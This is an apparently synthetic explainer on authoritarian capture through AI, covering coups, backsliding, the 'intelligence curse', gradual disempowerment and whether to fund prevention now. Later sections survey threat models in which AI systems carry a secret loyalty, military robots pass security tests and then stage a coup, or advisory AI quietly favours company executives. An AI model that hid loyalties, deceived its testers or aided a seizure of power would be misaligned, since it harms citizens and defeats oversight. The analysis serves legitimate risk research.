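# Authoritarian capture through AI, and whether to fund its prevention before present harms peak

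## What is authoritarian capture through AI, and why is its priority disputed?

Authoritarian capture through AI is a scenario in which a ruler, political faction or company uses advanced AI to gain control of a state and escape the checks that could restrain it or remove it from power. Some researchers consider this a catastrophic risk and want governments, companies and donors to fund prevention before the danger is acute, because a regime that no longer needed human soldiers or officials might be very hard to dislodge.

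Others answer that AI is already harming people, above all by taking their jobs. They think attention and money should go to those people first, because they regard capture as more speculative.

Arab News published two columns in October 2026 expressing versions of both views. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Kaushik Basu considered a handful of very rich people using AI to end democracy more realistic than AI agents turning on their makers. In *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, Yossi Mekelberg asked readers to consider first the thousands of entry-level jobs that AI could eliminate, and then the extreme scenarios. Mekelberg had human extinction in mind more than dictatorship, but his reasoning for considering job losses first applies to both.

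### What counts as capture

Authoritarian capture begins when nobody can take control of the state away from its ruler. Elections no longer determine who rules, judges cannot enforce their rulings, and the ruler can ignore a strike or a mutiny because machines do the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, points out that even dictators have so far relied on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people.

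Ordinary inequality leaves people able to correct it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men own around $1 trillion. Yet no single company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies, where voters can still tax billionaires.

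Market concentration comes closer to authoritarian capture, because a dominant company might turn its position into political power. Three firms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a 2025 estimate in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The worry there is that one fault could affect many customers at once, which is a matter for engineers and competition regulators. Concentration becomes a capture risk if the firms also gain power over the government that regulates them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, fear that the American dispute over data centres is hiding this kind of influence. But a large market share proves little by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated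 power has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

Authoritarian practices can also exist without an authoritarian state. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) distinguishes authoritarianism as a type of regime from authoritarianism as a set of practices that technology can support anywhere. For example, a police force in a democracy may use predictive software and answer to nobody for its errors. That is an authoritarian practice, but citizens can still vote out the government that permits it.

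A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. A self-coup is a coup by someone already in office, who uses that office to close the legislature or defy the courts. In democratic backsliding, an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press and the legislature, often without clearly breaking the law, until its opponents can no longer win. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and few democracies slide all the way to dictatorship. This is a good reason to doubt that capture will happen, so those who worry about it have to show that AI would remove whatever has made these outcomes rare.

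### Capture and AI takeover

AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power to pursue their own goals, is a more famous fear than authoritarian capture. Much of the discussion of takeover is about superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Whether such systems would pursue their own goals depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or operators intend.

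Authoritarian capture could result from successful alignment, unlike AI takeover, which results from a failure of alignment. A superintelligent system that does exactly what its operator intends would be an excellent tool for someone who wants to stay in office permanently. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "human takeover" as a separate challenge and rejects the common view that aligned AI would solve every other problem.

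Poor alignment does not rule out capture, though. Forethought describes plotters who use systems that only seem obedient. Their coup might succeed until the systems seized power for themselves. Obvious misalignment would deter plotters, since few people would launch a coup with systems that visibly ignored orders.

Some researchers think the distinction between a human power grab and an AI takeover is hardly worth drawing. *New 80k problem profile* reports their objections: most scenarios would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which was in charge, and most of the value of the future would be lost either way. They may well be right that the two would be hard to tell apart. The distinction still matters to a donor, because better alignment methods reduce the risk of AI takeover but could also give a would-be ruler more dependable AI systems.

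People could even lose control without anyone taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes economies and governments that gradually replace people with AI under competitive pressure, until voting and consumer choice have very little influence. This scenario overlaps with power concentration, the wider process by which fewer people come to make the decisions that matter. But it involves no coup or machine revolt, and it isn't authoritarian capture, which requires someone to take control.

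### Three possible captors

Among those who might attempt capture, a head of government starts with the most power, because the army, the police and the civil service already take lawful orders from that person. The main obstacles are the law and the readiness of soldiers and officials to refuse unlawful orders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in June 2026 that a fully automated drone army might obey orders that trained humans would object to (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

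An AI company trains the models, knows best how to use them, runs the data centres and may reach hundreds of millions of people every day. According to Amodei's January 2026 essay, *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, it lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what it would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least highly suspicious. Even so, his June essay cites the East India Company and the American corporations of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century boom, as precedents for companies growing powerful enough to capture a state or behave like one.

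An autocracy's rulers already control their own state. AI could end their remaining dependence on human followers, and if the country also pulled ahead of its rivals, they might gain power over other states. This is why Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his first concern, followed by democratic governments, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He runs an American AI company, so he has an obvious interest in that order. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that outsiders should ask whether the country is aggressive. This is partly fair, but it overlooks the danger to the Chinese people, whom Amodei names as the most likely victims. A government's present restraint abroad is also weak evidence of how it would act with an overwhelming military lead.

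Researchers disagree about who poses the greatest risk of capture. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) assigns most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government. Company leaders acting alone account for a much smaller share, mainly because their own government can see the threat growing and has the means to stop it. In one of the two routes assigned the most risk, an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company.

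### What AI can do in late 2026

In about four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei noted in June. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Within days Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports the post alongside calls in Congress for a halt. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. It concluded that the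 company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

It is harder to judge how close this comes to capture. In April 2025 Forethought set the threshold at AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and considered the systems of that time far below it. Systems have since moved closer to that threshold in cyber offence. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed in 2026 that frontier models can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside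 OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is widening. Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a machine can check. Plotting against a government is not such a task, so the fastest-rising scores may be a poor guide to the risk of capture.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Donors who compare causes often apply a test with three parts. Scale is how much is at stake. Neglectedness is how little others are already doing, and tractability is how much a further unit of effort would achieve. With suitable units the parts multiply:

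good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor, neglectedness, can dominate the result. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million. Another $1 million would have increased it by 25 per cent. Added to a hypothetical $4 billion scheme to retrain displaced workers, the same amount would increase funding by only 0.025 per cent. The retraining scheme could still be the better use of the money if each 1 per cent increase in funding solved a far larger share of its problem, or if its problem were much larger.

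How neglected the problem is depends on what counts as prevention. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people who worked on the AI-driven version, but it acknowledges that governments, courts, universities and civil society oppose concentrated power in general. If that broader work counts, the field is enormous. Its guide calls the scale of the problem "potentially very large" and says hardly anyone has tried enough to know how tractable it is. The guide ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but advises most readers to bear it in mind for now and leave direct work to those well placed to do it.

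### Before present harms peak

Job losses from AI are still growing while legislators, companies and foundations decide how to divide their money and attention. The dispute is therefore about whether preventing capture should get a share now or only after present harms have peaked, as well as how large that share should be.

Amodei's June essay describes policymakers as unusually open to action. Anthropic published two proposals with it: a law on testing frontier models and a policy framework for job displacement, which the company intends to back with substantial money. The testing law would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not seizure of power by people. Amodei addresses that separately, through ideas such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Some private money is going toward preventing such seizures of power.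 A grantmaker at Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, commented under *New 80k problem profile* that the risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover, hoped to see ten times as many people working usefully on it by 2027, and invited funding applications.

People can identify a peak in present harms only after it has passed. If job losses kept rising for twenty years, a rule of addressing present harms first would delay work on capture for twenty years, however the technology changed in the meantime. Those who want to act early have a similar problem, because nobody knows when protections would have to be ready.

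The two harms may also share a cause. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presents job loss as part of a wider surrender of human influence, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people because they needed people's work. If so, a programme that keeps people in work may also preserve one check on anyone trying to seize power.

### Likely, worse, or urgent?

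Arguments about priority tend to conflate three claims: that capture is likely, that it is worse than today's harms, and that money should be spent now on preventing it. Evidence for one may not support the others.

Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, a figure based largely on gut estimates. Basu considers capture more realistic than a revolt of the machines, but that judgement does not address whether capture is more likely than job displacement.

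How bad capture would be has to be argued separately from how likely it is. One commenter under *New 80k problem profile* was fairly relaxed about concentrated power even in a careless world, arguing that people soon run out of selfish uses for vast wealth and would then spend the rest on others. Someone who accepts this can think capture is probable and still rank it low, while someone who expects a tyranny lasting generations can rank it high even at a probability of 1 per cent.

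Forethought holds that protections must exist by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, so preparation "needs to start today". This assumes that useful protections take long to build and that people can design them before they know what the systems will look like. Amodei's account of earlier AI policy gives a reason to doubt this. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic feared that laws against risks that were still unclear would miss their target, so it settled for transparency rules. For the same reason, a donor could hold money back despite thinking capture both likely and terrible, while another who thinks it improbable could fund prevention now because a modest sum might buy safeguards that no sum could buy once a ruler had escaped every check.

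## How could AI let rulers do without the cooperation of the many?

The philosopher David Hume asked in *Of the First Principles of Government* why the many submit so easily to the few. He argued that the governed always have more force, so governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of despots. A Roman emperor, for example, might drive his defenceless subjects like animals, but he had to win over his guards, who obeyed only if they thought it was right or in their interest.

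Hume did not believe that fear could replace opinion. A tyrant can overpower few people by himself, so people fear him only if they expect others to carry out his orders. If machines carried out those orders, people would have good reason to fear him regardless of what anyone else believed.

Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, quotes Hume's remark and adds: "But perhaps no longer." The essay appeared in August on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which Ball leads, though he was giving his own views and not the company's. He considers concentration of power the largest and most serious risk from AI in the long run. His argument, which Kulveit and colleagues had already made in more detail, has five steps:

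1. A government needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out its decisions, and workers whose taxes pay for both.
2. All of these people can refuse. Soldiers can mutiny, officials can drag their feet, and workers can strike or hide their income.
3. Rulers therefore have to bargain with them, and people owe some of their rights and public services to that bargain.
4. AI could do the fighting and the administration, and earn the revenue.
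5. A ruler with such AI could ignore a refusal, and would have much less reason to bargain.

Elections also depend on this cooperation. A defeated president leaves office because soldiers, judges and officials treat the result as binding. Ball warns that people could go on voting for representatives while they lost their power.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers restrain a government in two ways. A government that badly mistreats the communities its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the world needed human control of nuclear weapons to avoid nuclear war, and doubts whether military AI would leave room for that kind of disobedience.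 It suggests that each country should perhaps insist that its adversaries keep people in command. That would give foreign governments an interest in preserving a check that a domestic ruler might be glad to lose.

Rulers need officials to apply their laws. These officials decide how strictly to enforce a rule and whom to report, and a police state needs a great many of them. According to Lionel Page's *AI and democracy* (2026), the East German secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in its last years, or roughly one in 60 of the country's about 16 million inhabitants. Page thinks that AI agents could watch everyone at a fraction of the cost, which would also remove the need for informants willing to betray their neighbours.

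Taxes make a government depend on a large part of the population. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that found states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even some autocracies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had to invest in education and the rule of law, and became democracies about two generations later. A government that drew most of its revenue from data centres would have less reason to extend schooling or political rights.

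### How many officers have to go along?

A simple calculation suggests how much automation could matter. Suppose that a leader wants to seize power illegally and needs n key officers to comply. If each does so independently with probability 0.95, then all comply with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6 per cent for 100 officers, 60 per cent for ten and 86 per cent for three. A plot that needed 100 officers would therefore almost certainly fail, even if each was very likely to obey, but it would probably succeed if AI did the work of 97 of them.

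The calculation exaggerates the protection by treating every officer as indispensable. A plot that needed only any 90 of the 100 would have enough willing officers about 99 per cent of the time, so automation could hardly improve its chances.

Assuming that officers decide independently is also unrealistic. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a list of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 to explain why some coups succeed. According to Orbach (2017), *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They joined the side they expected to win. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Little (2017), *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, models an army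 as many officers who want to join a coup only if others join too.

Suppose instead that half the time the plot looks likely to succeed, and each officer complies with probability 0.999. The other half of the time it looks doomed, and each complies with probability 0.901. The average is still 0.95, but the officers now tend to comply or refuse together.

| Officers needed | Chance that all comply if they decide independently | Chance that all comply if they follow the likely winner |
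|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% |

In this example, where the officers' decisions are linked, cutting their number from 100 to three roughly doubles the plot's chances. If the officers decided independently, the same cut would multiply the chances by about 145. The calculation that assumes independence therefore overstates both how much protection a state gets from needing many people and how much of that protection automation removes.

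Coordination does let refusal spread among officers, a strength that AI would remove. During the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's supporters persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and at the last moment they called off the attack on parliament. If they had relied on drones instead of soldiers, rumours of desertion would not have given them reason to expect disobedience.

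Ordinary citizens can set off such a collapse. In the model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, members of the elite learn from a protest, all at once and in public, how unpopular the leader is, which helps them move together against him. A ruler with automated forces would have less to fear from such a protest because the elite would be less of a threat to him.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the many have little influence over coups, because a faction's weight comes from its weapons, its place in the chain of command and its closeness to the centre of power, and numbers add nothing. If so, AI mainly threatens the leverage of a small circle that could otherwise remove the ruler. But Capozza's conclusion comes from a theoretical model, and Orbach gives a real case that counts against it. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major television station,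 but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks, which presumably helped partly because the tanks had human crews.

### A state that lives on AI income

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the argument about taxes most fully. The name adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than expected. A rentier state lives mainly on income from such a resource and needs little tax from its people. Drago and Laine fear that AI could put every government, and many companies, in this position.

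According to *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. Oil income weakens the first reason. AI could weaken both, because it could replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still has to employ. Unlike oil, AI keeps improving and does not run out, so governments would have less incentive to diversify their economies than Saudi Arabia has now.

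Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022. If taxes on AI companies and their largest customers pushed the corporate tax share towards the oil states' levels, that would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

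This part of the argument can be tested against decades of research on oil states. Ross (2015) reviewed that research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. One analysis in the review pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. No authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and 2008.

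Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, by contrast, followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not go with a loss of democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data from the published version of that study, which begin in 1800, and showed that the relationship had changed. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

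At present, the profits from AI go mainly to companies. The history of oil suggests that the danger of rulers doing without the public's cooperation would grow once a state taxed those companies heavily or took them over. Until then, a ruler who no longer depended on taxpayers would depend on the companies instead, which would be a partial check on the ruler but not one the public controls.

Oil states also differ widely. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the stable liberal democracies of Norway, Canada and Denmark, and Latin America, where dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it. Ross likewise found mixed results on whether oil weakens existing democracies. The comparison with oil therefore gives more reason to worry about the citizens of autocracies than about those of established democracies. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the curse, but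 note that it had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, advantages that few countries share.

Autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their people. *From rents to welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per head (a little over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014) that had each kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The paper attributes the difference to subversive movements that threatened Oman's rulers, who used welfare to win the population over. Its worldwide test found a similar effect in other oil-rich countries where rebels aimed at the central government.

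An autocrat with plenty of oil money can still be generous, but apparently because he fears a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last once rulers have AI, since surveillance could reveal a revolt early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat it. Oman's experience is some comfort about a state that only taxes AI, but much less about one that also uses AI to police its people.

### Losing influence without a plot

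The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone to want a dictatorship. Institutions have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing because they run on human work. This dependence is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

AI could erode rulers' need for the cooperation of the many through a series of sensible decisions. A ministry automates its casework because AI is faster and cheaper, or because a rival country has already done so. AI systems draft more of the laws, which become too complicated for people to understand, so politicians turn to AI to find out what the law is. Crime and petty corruption may fall and services may improve. Meanwhile, citizens find it harder to understand what the government is doing or change its course.

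Attempts to help people who lose their jobs to AI can give the government more power over them. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs and the government taxes AI to pay everyone an income. People are better off than they would have been without the payments. But they have lost leverage over the government because it no longer relies on their taxes, and it has gained leverage over them because they rely on its payments.

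Gradual disempowerment resembles the intelligence curse in many ways, and neither requires a conspiracy. They differ mainly in who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect people to control the powerful states and companies, at least for a while, and expect those people to keep most of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues think even politicians could lose control of decisions they nominally make. Applied to authoritarian capture, the intelligence curse describes a ruler who knows he no longer needs the public. Gradual disempowerment could remove the public's defences before any such ruler appeared, and he might then be only a figurehead.

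Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual disempowerment account leaves out conflict. In that account, every feedback makes the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening and organise for and against AI, with anger over job losses as one obvious cause. This may happen well before the most capable systems arrive, because people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened.

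This is a strong criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a less convincing reason to relax, because strikes, protests and elections work through the dependence on people that AI would reduce. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one country could resist automating for long if its rivals gained an advantage by doing it. Opposition might well succeed, but it would probably have to happen early and in several countries.

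### Who would still be needed?

AI is unlikely to take over everything a state does at once. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that slow progress in robotics will delay the transformation of the physical world, so people might still do manual work after AI has taken over office work. A government with fully automated ministries could still need people to repair power lines, guard data centres and service drones, and those people could refuse.

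How far this protects everyone else depends on how many indispensable workers there are. Millions would be hard to bribe, and many of them would share the public's grievances. A few thousand technicians would have great leverage, but a ruler could afford to make them rich. Rentier states already buy the loyalty of their elites and armies this way. Drago and Laine cite a much older precedent. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron later armed much of the population, and power spread out again.

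Some jobs may survive because people prefer to deal with a person. Ball told Marc Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, that human company might even become a luxury, but that this would help only if ordinary people's preferences still counted, which requires political and economic power to be widely spread. Drago and Laine similarly argue that parents may always want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from an educated population has no incentive to fund the school. Such work can therefore give people an income without giving them any power over a ruler.

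An AI system can obey a ruler without feeling loyal, though it may still be unreliable. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) observes that AI agents feel no attachment to a regime and do not suffer from punishment, so their "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms. They could break the law or work against the government that deployed them, which is a real danger for a ruler whose systems are badly aligned. But a malfunction is not a principled refusal to harm the public, and a system would reliably refuse unjust orders only if someone had trained it to.

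### Could AI strengthen citizens instead?

Page's essay considers a much happier prospect alongside that of a universal Stasi. Checking a politician's claims, past statements and expenses takes time and expertise that most people lack. AI could spread power more widely by making such checks easy enough for anyone, and politicians who knew this might be more careful about what they said and did.

There is some evidence that AI can help citizens inform themselves and scrutinize politicians. In an experiment with around 3,000 participants, people who used AI models to look into political questions became better informed and better at telling true statements from false ones. In Brazil, activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor* in 2016. Its software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them for anyone to examine.

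Both examples are modest. Participants in the experiment learned about as much as people using ordinary internet searches, and two decades of search engines have not made politicians noticeably more truthful. Rosie can find a dubious claim, but auditors, prosecutors or voters still have to act on it. Information helps people decide when to refuse to cooperate, but an accurate account of a ruler's misdeeds will not remove him if he no longer needs their cooperation.

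Using AI to make government actions easy to scrutinize could still be valuable while rulers need people's cooperation, especially because it could help people coordinate. An official who privately suspects that an order is illegal may comply because everyone else seems to. If thousands of people can establish the facts within an hour, and can see that others have done so, each has more reason to expect others to refuse too. AI might also help citizens notice that a government is automating its police or courts while there is still time to object.

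Page's argument depends on AI systems serving the people who use them, and on competition and transparency stopping AI companies from slanting the answers in anyone's favour. A leader with a major AI company on his side could break that condition without deploying soldiers, because the company could alter the systems people use to check on him.

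## By what routes could a small group capture a state, and how likely is it?

A would-be ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI still has to control the AI. In an April 2025 Forethought study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risk factors that could give a small group that control. Institutions could adopt AI workforces loyal to a single leader, someone could build systems with a secret loyalty, or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and they do not treat established democracies as safe.

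### Whom would the AI obey?

A government that automates its army has to decide whose orders the machines follow when orders conflict. The law may require them to refuse an illegal command from the president, as a soldier should. Forethought fears that a powerful president would press for machines that put the president's commands above the law. It expects armed forces to be cautious about full autonomy, but a country afraid of falling behind a rival might deploy such weapons before it had adequate safeguards.

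A similar takeover could happen through the civil service without weapons. AI systems that answered only to the head of government could watch opponents, censor the press and write propaganda, which might lead to a self-coup. Afterwards the ruler could replace even the people who had helped him, which gives potential accomplices a selfish reason to refuse if they foresee this.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone it should. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, but spies have to be recruited one at a time, whereas a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Officials or foreign governments might try to create secret loyalties, but Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their staff with AI that obeys only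 them, leaving no employee in a position to object.

In one of the study's examples, military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. This is more speculative than an army that is openly loyal to a would-be ruler, because the plotter would have to deceive the government's testers and anyone else able to inspect the robots, then keep the secret until the armed forces depended on the machines.

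A small group could also seize power through exclusive access to AI systems, even if the systems had no hidden loyalty to it. Senior people in a company or government could withhold the best systems from everyone else and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking until they were strong enough to stage a coup. People can have good reasons for withholding a system at first. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* recounts that Anthropic delayed the wide release of its model Mythos because it was too good at hacking, and meant to use it first to find flaws in critical software. That precaution seems sensible, but it also left a small group with a capability that nobody else could buy.

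The power that exclusive access gives depends on how far behind everyone else is. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in ability. If research ran twice as fast, a three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the old speed, and if it ran ten times as fast, two and a half years.

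If one company had a lead that large, police and armed forces might have to rely on its AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra warns that if the AI were loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

### Military coups, conventional coups and backsliding

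Forethought separates coups that use military AI from conventional coups and backsliding. In a military AI coup, whoever controls enough armed machines uses them against the government. 80,000 Hours suggests that a plotter could gain control through a command structure that makes the machines obey an official instead of the law, through a secret loyalty built into them, or by hacking. A country or company with a strong lead in cyber offence might disable many military systems at once, or use them to stage the coup.

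The plotters might not need to control the whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. This fits Singh's finding that officers join the side they expect to win. If drones secured the capital within an hour, officers elsewhere might accept the result even if none of them had wanted it. But this route requires an army that has already bought enough autonomous weapons to take a capital and has given control of them to few enough people.

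In a conventional coup, people still do the fighting. AI could help plotters plan and persuade other units to stay in their barracks. Because such a coup needs no robot army, it could become possible sooner, but soldiers could refuse to take part.

An elected leader who relied on backsliding could use AI in the ministries to identify and harass opponents gradually. Each step could look like ordinary administration, so judges and soldiers might never face one obvious moment to refuse. Surveillance and propaganda also require much less capable AI than a military coup does. But backsliding usually takes years, during which the leader can still lose an election or a court case.

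80,000 Hours adds a route that it admits sounds like science fiction. After a large enough intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems), one group might have such a cognitive advantage that it could persuade others to give up power or quickly build a secret military force. The group would not have to control any existing institution beforehand, but it would need both the explosion and a very long lead over everyone else.

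### Wealth and public understanding

The 80,000 Hours profile, which Hadshar also wrote, lists seizing an institution as one of three forces. Another is economic dominance, which could make some people rich enough to sway or bypass governments. The third is interference with public understanding, which could leave most people unable to see what was happening or to act together in their own interest.

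The economic argument is that AI could reduce the number of people a large undertaking needs. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone working on that scale has to convince many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A company with a large AI workforce could skip most of that persuasion. It would also pay fewer wages, so more of its income would go to its owners.

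A few companies already control most of the necessary hardware. According to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, NVIDIA's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Somebody could exploit these bottlenecks, but the firms do not act as one and several depend on each other, so the figures do not describe a group that already holds power.

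Noahpinion describes how cybersecurity could concentrate the profits further. A bank whose attackers use the best available model needs one at least as good to defend itself. Attackers and defenders then both keep buying the latest models from the few companies that make them.

Each of the three forces can strengthen the others. Someone who has seized a government or a leading company finds it easier to amass wealth and control information. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a later seizure easier. People who cannot tell what is happening will struggle to stop anyone from seizing power or amassing wealth. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which force matters most.

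The profile illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex automates AI research, and the American government, fearing China, places all AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's economic models predict that this would lead to collapse and Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control of the council outright, but they don't need to, because the AI systems that draft and assess its proposals already favour them.

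Apex never stages a coup in the scenario, and there is no mention of elections stopping. Hadshar described a similar future in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which voters choose the candidate who offers them the nicest material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Whether that is authoritarian capture depends on whether voters could still remove the oligarchs if they tried.

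The Apex story would come true only if several things happened together: the American economy triples while other countries stagnate, nearly all news and advice passes through systems from two companies, and nobody outside can show that the advice is biased. A rival with a comparably good model could expose the bias, as could a government that bought its advice from several suppliers. The story is less useful as a forecast than for showing how a council created to protect a country from a foreign rival could remove one domestic check after another.

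### Whom does Amodei fear most?

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among possible captors, democratic governments second, and AI companies last. But Forethought lists the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup. The two are partly answering different questions, since a ruling party that already controls its state does not need a coup.

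Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies in Amodei's essay more worthwhile than its warnings. According to The Decoder, Amodei's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He supports using AI to weaken autocracies from within. He is more hesitant about autonomous weapons and AI that makes strategic decisions, mainly because they could leave too few "fingers on the button".

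He hesitates because he ranks democratic governments second, since weapons bought to deter an autocracy could also serve a president who refused to leave office. The Decoder reports that critics doubt Anthropic itself keeps enough distance from this danger, citing its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

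### What the 23 per cent estimate means

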